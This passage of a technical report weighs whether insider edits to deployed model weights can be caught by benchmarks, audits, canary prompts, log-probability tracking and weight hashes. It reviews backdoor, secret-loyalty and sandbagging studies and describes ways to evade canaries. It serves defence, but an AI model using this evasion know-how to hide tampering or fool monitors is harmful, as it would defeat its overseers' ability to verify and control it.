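| Low-rank fine-tune, merged | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 477.5 million (96.66%) | Backdoor worked 100% of the time | Yes, accuracy 95.4% to 94.9% | Wang, Lu and Li |
| Full fine-tune | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 493.3 million (99.84%) | Backdoor worked 100% of the time | Yes, accuracy 94.8% to 94.0% | Wang, Lu and Li |

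### Are direct edits easy to spot?

Banerjee and Aarne base their low ranking of direct weight edits on two examples, pruning and added noise, which both change many weights. Pruning even 10% of an 8.19-billion-weight model would set 819 million weights to zero, about 9,500 times as many as Lazarus changed. Adding noise throughout the model would alter nearly all its weights.

Their check for noise relies on the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. On text that the original model wrote, the expected rise in loss after an edit equals the KL divergence, so for Lazarus it would be between 0.0022 and 0.018 nats. For comparison, Llama-2-7B's loss on Wikipedia text is about 2.1 nats. A rise of 0.1% to 0.8% is far smaller than the sharp jump that Banerjee and Aarne describe, and a company that tolerates small differences from quantization could easily dismiss it.

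Direct edits can leave traces. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, whereas their backdoor changes a few lists of weights by a lot, and they built a detector that caught most of their own edited checkpoints. But someone has to look for that pattern, and pruning and noise are weak tests of how hard it is to find. The case for giving direct edits a low priority looks weak when an insider already has write access and needs to change only 172 kilobytes.

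### How small could a lasting loyalty be?

Lazarus produces one fixed response to one trigger. A model with a secret loyalty would have to recognize opportunities to help its master in many different situations, decide how to help, and avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate how large an edit this would take, and none of the experiments in the table tested it.

There is some reason to think a harmful edit could be small. Banerjee and Aarne argue that a backdoor and a secret loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is, and that the same attack method could produce either. If a model can already plan and deceive, an edit would only have to redirect those skills. Zeng and colleagues cite attacks that edit weights so that a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. These edits change a general tendency rather than producing a fixed string of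 text, although the change still depends on a trigger.

The main reason for doubt is that a loyalty has no trigger to confine it to certain inputs. Zeng and colleagues' theoretical guarantee that normal behavior survives assumes that the model can cleanly separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A loyalty that operates across everyday work would therefore be harder to add without disturbing other behavior.

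Counting the possible edits helps only for the smallest changes. An 8.19-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format has about 131 billion bits, so there are about 131 billion possible single-bit edits. It seems very unlikely that any of them would turn the model into a competent, secretive agent for a particular person. The weights of seven neurons contain about 1.4 million bits, which can be changed in vastly more combinations, and counting can't rule out that one of those would create such an agent.

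At the other extreme, an insider could swap in an entirely different model, so in principle the size of the edit doesn't limit the attacker. Researchers could narrow the range by training a loyalty into a test model, then shrinking the edit in steps and checking after each one whether the model still shows the loyalty in unfamiliar situations. Some attackers may not need a loyalty, since a single triggered command can hand control to a program outside the model.

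## Would ordinary capability and safety tests notice?

Tests run before release cannot reveal an edit made afterward, so a company must rerun them on the served weights to have any chance of noticing one. Rerunning them would probably expose an edit that makes the model much worse or gives it a strong general bias. It would probably miss a small backdoor, because the backdoor's effect on benchmark scores can be smaller than the noise and the test inputs are unlikely to contain its trigger.

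### What a benchmark can resolve

If a model passes a fraction p of N tasks, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p)/N)

Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B before and after their six-neuron edit on 88 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one attempt per task and the trigger absent. The clean model passed 41 tasks (46.59%) and the edited one passed 37 (42.05%). Each score has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(5.3² + 5.3²), or about 7.5 points. The 4.5-point gap is only 0.6 standard errors.

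*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that error bars of this kind are unreliable on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. But an exact test leads to the same conclusion, because a gap at least this large would occur about 65% of the time if the edit had made no difference.

Zeng and colleagues tested two edited versions of a model, one with a backdoor trigger in the user's request and one with a trigger that appears later, while the agent is working. They gave both versions and the original model the 2025 and 2026 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, with 30 problems a year and eight attempts at each. The 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from a drop of 19 points to a gain of 10, so the result doesn't show that the edit was harmless. They call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks", which is fair for a test this small, but a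 larger one might reveal real damage.

| Test | Clean | Edited, trigger in request | Edited, trigger appears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.59% | 42.05% | 42.05% |
| AIME 2025, average attempt | 61.67% | 57.50% | 60.42% |
| AIME 2026, average attempt | 65.83% | 65.42% | 65.83% |
| AIME 2025, solved at least once | 76.67% | 73.33% | 73.33% |
| AIME 2026, solved at least once | 83.33% | 80.00% | 76.67% |

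Nine of the edited models' ten scores are lower than the corresponding clean scores and the other is equal, which hints at a small real drop in performance. But the comparisons overlap, because both edited models are compared with the same clean runs and the two AIME measures use the same answers. The largest gap in the table, from 83.33% to 76.67%, is two problems out of 30.

Repeating a test makes small changes to a model easier to detect. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. A check for changes to a model can use the same questions both times, so only the second kind matters, and averaging over many attempts reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models' scores must differ by about 11 points for a simple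 comparison to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated attempts lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. A company might need as many as 22 attempts at each of the 88 Terminal-Bench tasks, or about 1,900 runs per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 4.5 points. A one-point drop could take about 20 times as many. Larger question sets also help, but they can still leave small differences unresolved. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, and whether the difference was statistically significant depended on which statistical test was used.

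Safety tests are even less able to detect small changes, because harmful answers are usually rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often eight public test suites could distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. The suites could do this between 15% and 59% of the time, depending on their size. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. An insider's edit that raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 1% would therefore have a good chance of passing any one of the eight.

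### The chance of hitting the trigger

More precise scores don't help if the test never activates the backdoor. If a share q of test inputs contains the trigger, the probability that none of N independent inputs contains it is (1 − q)^N. When q is one in a million and N is 10,000, that probability is about 99%.

| Share of test inputs with the trigger | 500 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 1 million inputs |
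|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 1% |

A tester needs about 3/q inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger, where q is the fraction of inputs that contain it. If q is one in a million, that is 3 million inputs. A person or an automated check must then recognize the bad answer. A service that handled a billion requests with the same mix of inputs would receive the trigger about 1,000 times.

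Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures that appear only when a model receives far more queries than it did in testing. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behavior, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to as many as 1,000 times more queries. This seems unlikely to work for a well-made backdoor, because the test queries give no trend to extrapolate if the behavior has almost no chance of appearing without the trigger.

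The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because q is the share of *test* inputs with the trigger, and an attacker can pick a trigger that is common in real use but absent from tests. Zeng and colleagues open their paper with the example of an agent that misbehaves when it sees the date January 1, 2027 in the terminal. Ordinary tests run in 2026 would be unlikely to include that date, however many there were.

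Kaur argues that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Test writers also tend to produce many prompts from one template, so the number of prompts in a benchmark overstates how much it covers. In Kaur's example, with groups of 25 related prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 290 independent ones.

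### What happens when auditors go looking

A skilled auditor who searches for hidden behavior should do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines an audit that draws out bad behavior from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the harm rate in question is one in a thousand, a single clean result from this audit would give about as much evidence as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. Those percentages are invented, and measuring the real ones requires models known to be bad. Researchers have been building such models since at least 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues showed that "sleeper agent" backdoors could survive safety training.

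The closest test of a secret loyalty is Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favoring that politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations that met this condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not.

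Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five prompting techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. The detection rate was 0% when the prompts assumed only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and also when they drew on knowledge of what activated the loyalty. When they drew on the politician's identity instead, the best technique detected the loyalty 17% of the time. Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

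Petri, an automated auditing agent, did no better. It could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals unless it was given both the politician and the activating condition. Even with both, the comparison was hard to interpret because the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats the existence of a specific beneficiary as a starting point for defenders. In principle, an auditor could test every plausible beneficiary with every plausible condition, but with 100 beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 audits of each pair, the search would take 200,000 audits.

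Auditors do better when the behavior is less narrow. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it would rarely admit to. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

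These rates are generous in some ways, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had something to find, so the experiment did not measure false alarms. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might find more.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test at the UK AI Security Institute in which false alarms were a serious problem. One team prepared five models, including two designed to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two, and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, catching one underperforming model but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two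 out of five right, which is still worse than guessing.

Detection has had some success on narrower tasks. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) describes a method that asks text classifiers to explain their labels and scores whether each explanation is grounded in the input. Without knowing the trigger, the method beat every detector it was compared with on four common types of backdoor, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. It was weaker against attacks designed to disguise the explanations, and even an extended version did not close that gap. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that models with its stronger backdoors were indistinguishable from normal models when auditors looked only at outputs and did not know the trigger. Auditors who knew the trigger could detect the backdoor with direct queries.

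Researchers made most of these models by fine-tuning rather than editing a few neurons. That probably matters little, since an auditor who sees only a model's answers cannot tell how many weights changed. A more important difference is that a company looking for an insider's edit should still have the version it approved, while most of these auditors had no original to compare with.

### The undetectability theorem

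In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that if one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, a malicious trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier, and no efficient test of the classifier's answers can find it. They also proved that if certain lattice problems are hard, the trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks even from someone who reads all the weights.

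A company can get around both results with a trusted copy of the original weights, but only if it compares the weights themselves, not just the models' answers. In the first construction, someone without the secret key cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even if they can query both. But the classifiers do behave differently on some inputs, so their weights or structure must differ, and a complete comparison would find the difference. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone reading the weights.

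In the second construction, the trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training, so a clean version of the model never exists. The theorem guarantees that the weights look like the product of honest training, but not that they match a file the company saved earlier. If an insider edits the model after approval, the company can detect the change by comparing the deployed weights with the approved copy, unless the insider can also alter that copy or interfere with the comparison. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was there before approval.

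*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from poisoned training data but not from direct edits to the weights. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn to recognize it by running the same training. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which ordinary tests don't supply. The proof doesn't cover direct edits, so an insider with write access could in theory still use the stronger forms of hiding, which makes the trusted copy more valuable.

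### What ordinary tests do catch

Ordinary tests are good at finding large or frequent changes. If a model normally gets 70% of questions right and a flipped bit reduces that to zero, ten questions are enough to detect the change, because the undamaged model would get all ten wrong only about six times in a million. Tests can also find behavior that appears in 1% of answers, since 299 independent prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seven of the eight suites that Kaur examined have at least that many prompts.

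Strong biases tend to show up in ordinary conversation. Using only chat, the investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment reliably recognized flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond. It also identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

Ordinary tests can detect a crude edit even if they never activate the backdoor. In testing, a cruder version of Lazarus never produced its planned output without the trigger, but on Nemotron-Terminal-8B it shifted the model's ordinary predictions by 2.8 nats in one setting and 6.9 in another. On text that the original model wrote, those shifts would multiply perplexity by about 17 and 1,000. Zeng and colleagues don't report benchmark scores for these versions, but damage that large should be obvious. Refining the edit reduced both shifts to about 0.002 nats. On Gemma-4-31B, one of the crude edits shifted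 predictions by only 0.0043 nats, so even a fairly careless attacker's edit might go undetected by benchmarks.

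## Can fixed test prompts reveal that a model has changed?

A canary prompt is a fixed input that someone sends to a model repeatedly, comparing the output with a stored reference each time. Only a change in the output matters, so the prompt doesn't need a correct answer as a benchmark question does. Canary prompts can reveal the effect of a single step of fine-tuning, which a benchmark would probably miss. But the researchers who developed the main methods tested them mostly on changes spread across a large part of a model. A small backdoor might barely affect the output for any canary prompt.

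### Sensitive samples

The idea of using fixed test inputs to detect model changes came from image recognition. In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) considered a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and afterward can only send it inputs and read the outputs. The customer couldn't rely on a digest of the weights from the service, because a dishonest provider could report the original model's digest while running a different model. So they looked for "sensitive samples", inputs whose outputs depend as strongly as possible on the weights.

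If someone changes the weights W by a small amount Δw, the output f for an input x changes by approximately:

f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x) ≈ g · Δw

Here g is the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how strongly the output responds to each weight. The customer doesn't know Δw in advance, so He and colleagues made g as large as they could. They did this by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary photo in small steps while keeping it close to the original.

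Sensitive samples worked well against the attacks of the time. Two of them exposed a backdoored face-recognition model 99.8% of the time. On a traffic-sign model altered to misread stop signs, two sensitive samples almost always detected the change, while two ordinary photos did so only 10.6% of the time. The tests raised no false alarms, because these models always gave the same output for the same image.

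Even a sensitive sample cannot test every weight. If a neuron outputs zero for a given image, editing the weights that carry its output to the next layer doesn't change the model's answer. So He and colleagues picked sets of samples that activated as many different neurons as possible. In their example, ten samples still left about a fifth of one layer's neurons inactive.

Detection also depended on how many weights had changed. On a simple one-layer network, the method caught more than 95% of random changes to 1% of the weights. Lazarus, the seven-neuron backdoor that Zeng and colleagues built, changed about 0.001% of the weights in its model.

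### Sensitive prompts for language models

Language models are harder to check because an unaltered model can answer the same prompt in different ways. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by recording the 50 most probable first tokens for each sensitive prompt. The check flags the model if any answer starts with a token outside that prompt's list.

They tried this on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. With five prompts, the detection rate was at least 99.6% for backdoors they had added by fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, and at least 99.2% for quantization. A single prompt was much less reliable, with a detection rate as low as 43.4% for one quantized model.

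Later that year, many of the same researchers refined the approach in *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025). They sent each prompt up to 100 times and also compared how often each token appeared, allowing for the possibility that the operator had only changed the temperature. After ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data, one prompt detected the change 37.65% of the time and five prompts detected it 98.80% of the time.

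The false-positive rate with five prompts ranged from 0.01% to 0.54%, depending on the model. A company that checked 1,000 servers every hour would run 24,000 checks a day, so it would get two or three false alarms a day at the lower rate and about 130 at the higher one.

### Log-probability tracking

Creating the prompts for both of those methods takes some work and requires access to the model's weights. Log-probability tracking works with almost any short prompt. Chauvin and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, used the single letter "x".

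The tester sends the prompt, asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services that provide these typically return between 5 and 20. The values vary slightly from one request to the next, mainly because of batching, so the tester repeats the request several times and averages the log probability of each token. Later, the tester collects a second set of samples and calculates the mean absolute difference:

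S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, a_i is the average log probability of token i in the reference samples, and b_i is its average in the new ones. When a token is missing from one response's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, since the missing token's log probability can't be higher.

As an example, suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and four samples in each set:

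| Sample | A, reference | A, new | B, reference | B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | −0.75 | −1.40 | −1.31 |
| 2 | −0.72 | −0.77 | −1.37 | −1.29 |
| 3 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −1.41 | −1.32 |
| 4 | −0.71 | −0.76 | −1.38 | −1.30 |
| Average | −0.705 | −0.755 | −1.390 | −1.305 |

The averages differ by 0.050 for A and 0.085 for B, so S is 0.0675. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the eight samples into two groups of four should give a similar S. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped give an S as high as 0.0675, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

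With ten samples in each set, as in Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, there are 184,756 possible divisions. The test can then produce much smaller p-values, and the tester needs to try only a random selection of the divisions.

### How small a change can it detect?

To measure this, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned, by ordinary or low-rank methods, on between 1 and 512 examples. Others have a share of their weights set to zero, and the rest have random noise added to all their weights. They applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, producing 290 altered models.

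Log-probability tracking has been compared with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and with model equality testing, a method developed by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin. Model equality testing collects a set of 50-token answers to 25 prompts from each model and counts the positions at which pairs of answers differ. If answers from different sets differ more than answers within a set, the models probably differ too.

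The table gives each method's AUC, or area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen comparison involving an altered model higher than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the smallest share of weights that Chauvin and colleagues could set to zero with the method still reaching an AUC of at least 0.9.

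| Method | Average AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year | Smallest share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 | 1 in 1,024, or fewer |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 | 1 in 16 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 | 1 in 2 |

Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Its average AUC is only slightly higher than that of the algebra questions, and the confidence intervals overlap, but it costs over 2,000 times less. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. Price matters for constant monitoring. An earlier project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

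A method with a high AUC can still fail as an alarm. AUC averages performance over every possible threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag a large share of unaltered models. A check that runs every hour on every server needs a very low false-positive rate, and at that rate a method with a good AUC may miss most small changes.

Low-rank fine-tuning was hard for all three methods to detect. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, one low-rank step moved the weights only about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step, measured by Euclidean distance. It took 256 low-rank steps to move them as far as one ordinary step did.

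These changes were very small, and a low-rank update that taught the model a backdoor would presumably be larger. In Bai and colleagues' tests, five sensitive prompts detected low-rank backdoors at least 99.8% of the time.

### Monitoring live services

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

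This was a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but it made the monitoring far less sensitive than the laboratory tests. The example above, with an S of 0.0675 and a p-value of 0.03, would have fallen well short of the threshold. The 37 suspected changes they found, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, therefore include only large shifts, and the monitoring would have missed any small edits to these models.

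Access is another problem. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check more expensive.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most probable first token. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time it receives the same prompt. On a border input, tiny numerical differences between requests determine which of the tied tokens the model outputs, so the first token varies. Even a slight change to the weights usually makes one token clearly more probable,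 and the others stop appearing.

Border inputs are easy to find. The tester sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any that produce different answers. Exact ties are fairly common because computers round their numbers; without rounding, they would almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues recorded 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Each later check used three new answers per prompt.

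Their theory explains why low temperatures help. For a small change to the weights, the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/τ²) hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h

In this formula, τ is the temperature and h is the direction of the change, with one number for each weight. J contains the response of each logit to each weight. Σ(p) is a matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, that describes the randomness in the choice of token. If only two tokens matter, the formula reduces to:

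SNR² = p(1 − p) × (d/τ)²

Here p is the probability of one of the tokens at temperature τ, and d is the difference between the change's effects on the two logits. Lowering the temperature makes d/τ larger. But unless the tokens are tied, it also pushes p toward 0 or 1, and p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than (1/τ)² grows. With d set to 1, the values of SNR² are:

| Temperature | Tokens exactly tied | One logit higher by 1 |
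|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

Chauvin and colleagues describe a phase transition in which, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal grows without limit on border inputs and vanishes on all other prompts.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only output text reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

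Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, to find out how widely the method could work. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and on up to 78% with more prompts and some extra spending on reasoning models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first output token was not visible.

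They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days, and found eight changes. In one of these, which its public changelog confirms, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. That change is much easier to detect than an insider's edit.

The rule for live monitoring also required a shift to last at least four days. A rule like this is necessary with so few samples, because if two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed.

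### Why a deliberate edit is different

Under the B3IT guarantee, the signal grows without limit only if the change affects the tied logits differently, so that d isn't zero. Chauvin and colleagues note that this condition holds for "almost every direction" of change, and with probability one if the direction is random.

A small edit in a random direction has essentially no chance of being invisible to a canary with two tied tokens, but an insider can deliberately choose an edit that is. In a model with 8.19 billion weights, each such canary rules out only one dimension of invisible small edits. Five canaries would still leave about 8.19 billion dimensions in which a small edit has no effect on any of them.

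The theory behind the other methods has the same gap. He et al. made g large, but g · Δw is zero for any edit at right angles to g. Bai et al. proved that more sensitive prompts produce larger expected shifts in the output, but they assumed that the tampering is random and equally likely to go in any direction.

An attacker might evade the canaries without knowing what they are. Canaries don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the better the backdoor preserves normal behavior on inputs without the trigger, the less the model's responses to the canaries will change.

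Even the more carefully fitted version of Lazarus changed ordinary predictions by an average of 0.0022 nats. A change of that size would shift the gap between the log probabilities of two equally likely tokens by about 0.13 nats. That is about twice the typical shift between GPU types, so repeated sampling on a single type might well reveal it. But if most of the effect fell on a few unusual inputs, a canary such as "x" could show almost no change.

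None of the papers that introduced these methods includes an experiment that could settle this. Chauvin and colleagues did not test a backdoor of any kind in either of their papers. The extended TinyChange benchmark includes versions with as few as one weight in a million set to zero, a smaller share than Lazarus changed. But those weights were chosen at random or because they were closest to zero, not to produce a hidden behavior.

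Bai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both tested backdoors, but they made all of them by fine-tuning. The most localized ones changed the last three layers, which contain hundreds of millions of weights in the larger models. A useful next step would be to run all of these methods on Zeng and colleagues' edited models and report detection rates at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The prompts would cost only a few dollars per model per year.

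### Keeping canaries secret and changing them

A canary is much less useful once an insider knows which prompt it uses. Bai and colleagues gave half of their prompts to a simulated attacker, who fine-tuned the last three layers of a model while trying to keep its answers to those prompts the same. The detection rate for a single leaked prompt fell to 0%, while the rate for prompts the attacker had not seen fell only slightly.

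Test prompts are hard to keep secret when they look strange. An hourly request for a one-token reply to "x" is easy to spot. Bai and colleagues' optimized prompts were even more conspicuous, averaging a perplexity of about 5.6 million, compared with 20 for ordinary text of the same length. An insider who controls the serving system and can recognize the test prompts could arrange for them to receive normal answers.

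Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider who tried this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and more damage to its reputation than the hidden change would cause. Those risks may deter a company, but they are a weak deterrent for an insider already risking dismissal or prosecution.

More natural prompts are less sensitive. When Bai and colleagues forced their prompts to stay close to ordinary text, perplexity fell to about 66. However, one prompt detected only 27.6% of changes, while five detected 93.4%. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for image classifiers, where making a test input more sensitive to tampering also makes it easier to recognize.

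Regularly replacing the canaries not only limits the damage from leaks but also raises the chance of catching an edit that affects only some prompts. Suppose an edit noticeably changes the output on 1% of prompts. Five fixed canaries have about a 5% chance of including an affected prompt. If they don't, sending them again every hour won't help, because repetition only averages away noise. Five new canaries every hour would have a 70% chance of finding the edit within a day and a 99.98% chance within a week. This works only if the edit affects a reasonable share of ordinary prompts. At this rate, an edit that changes one prompt in a million would probably go undetected for years.

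A company with its own GPUs can easily make new prompts. Hu and colleagues needed about eight hours on two GPUs to make 100 optimized prompts for a 7-billion-weight model, and random short prompts take almost no compute to make.

### Alarms from legitimate updates

Canaries also detect authorized changes. He and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since the customer must create new sensitive samples after every update. The newer methods also react to different chips, new inference software and edits to the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a user may care about any change in behavior. But a security team that gets an alarm with every software update will soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

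Company staff can match each alarm to a list of planned changes, but an insider could exploit this by editing the weights during a routine update, when staff expect an alarm. If staff then recorded new reference outputs from the live service, the altered model would become the standard for all later checks. To avoid this, they need to generate the new references from the approved checkpoint on a machine that the deployment team doesn't control.

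The rolling comparison that Chauvin and colleagues used on live endpoints has a related weakness. It compares each day's samples with the previous day's, so a sudden change produces a signal for only about two days. If someone wrongly dismisses the alarm, the monitoring won't raise it again. A fixed reference would keep showing the difference until someone explained it.

### What a company can compare internally

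An outside user can only compare the model's current outputs with ones collected earlier. If the insider edited the weights before monitoring began, the earlier outputs already reflect the edit. A company with a trusted copy of the approved weights can write a new prompt at any time and run it on both that copy and the served model. It can therefore easily keep changing its test prompts, and in principle it can also run real user requests on both models.

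It can also compare the logits for every token in the vocabulary, while an outside user gets at most 20 log probabilities and often none. If both copies run on the same type of chip with fixed-order arithmetic, identical weights should give identical logits, so even a difference in the last digit would be enough to raise an alarm.

That test would be much harder for an edit like Lazarus to pass. Neurons in most current language models rarely output exactly zero, so even an edit designed to stay inactive would probably change a few digits, unless rounding removed the difference. But the comparison would have to run on the production servers, and fixed-order arithmetic would slow them down.

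A company can also send canaries to each server individually, whereas an outside user's prompts go wherever the provider routes them. If an insider altered the servers that handle 0.8% of requests, the share initially affected by Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, a user who sent one prompt an hour would have an 82% chance of reaching only unaltered servers in a day.

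## What do hashes and signatures of the weights prove?

A company that holds a trusted copy of the audited weights can compare files instead of the model's answers. It doesn't have to send the whole copy to every server, because a 32-byte digest is enough to check whether a file is identical to the approved one. This check catches an edit of any size, but it covers only the bytes that someone hashes, which may not be the weights the model is using to answer users.

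### Hashes and digests

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, produces a digest of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. It processes the input in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block with the result of the previous one, so every bit of the input affects the final digest. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties that make such a function secure: it is difficult to find an input that gives a particular digest, and difficult to find any two different inputs that give the same digest.

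The text characters "0" and "1" differ by a single bit, but their SHA-256 digests begin 5feceb66 and 6b86b273, and the remaining digits are just as different.

The size of an edit can't be inferred from how much the digest changes. Flipping the last fraction bit of one weight is unlikely to affect any benchmark or canary prompt, but it changes the file's digest as much as swapping in another model would.

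Behavioral tests need more samples as edits get subtler, but comparing digests takes the same work whether the insider changed one bit or every weight. Identical bytes always give identical digests, so unchanged weights don't trigger the false alarms that canary prompts did. A mismatch can still have an innocent cause, such as a damaged disk or an outdated file.

An insider could try to build an altered file with the same digest as the approved one, which would take about 2^256 attempts by brute force. Someone who prepares both files before approval can use any matching pair, but finding one still takes about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

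These figures don't apply to every hash function. *gguf-hash*, a tool for checking models in the GGUF file format, uses a 64-bit function called xxHash by default and offers SHA-256 as an option. xxHash is good for finding accidental damage, but its designers did not build it to resist someone deliberately looking for a match.

### Finding the altered chunk with a Merkle tree

A single digest shows that a file has changed but not where. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the data in chunks. The digests of the chunks are the leaves of the tree. Each pair of neighboring digests is joined and hashed to give one digest on the level above, until only one, the root, remains. With four chunks, the calculation is:

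h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Here H is the hash function, h₁ to h₄ are the digests of the chunks, and ‖ means joining two digests end to end.

Suppose a large model's weights take up one tebibyte (2^40 bytes) and each chunk is one mebibyte (2^20 bytes). There are then 2^40 ÷ 2^20 = 2^20 chunks, or 1,048,576. Each level of the hash tree has half as many digests as the one below, so the root is 20 levels above the leaves.

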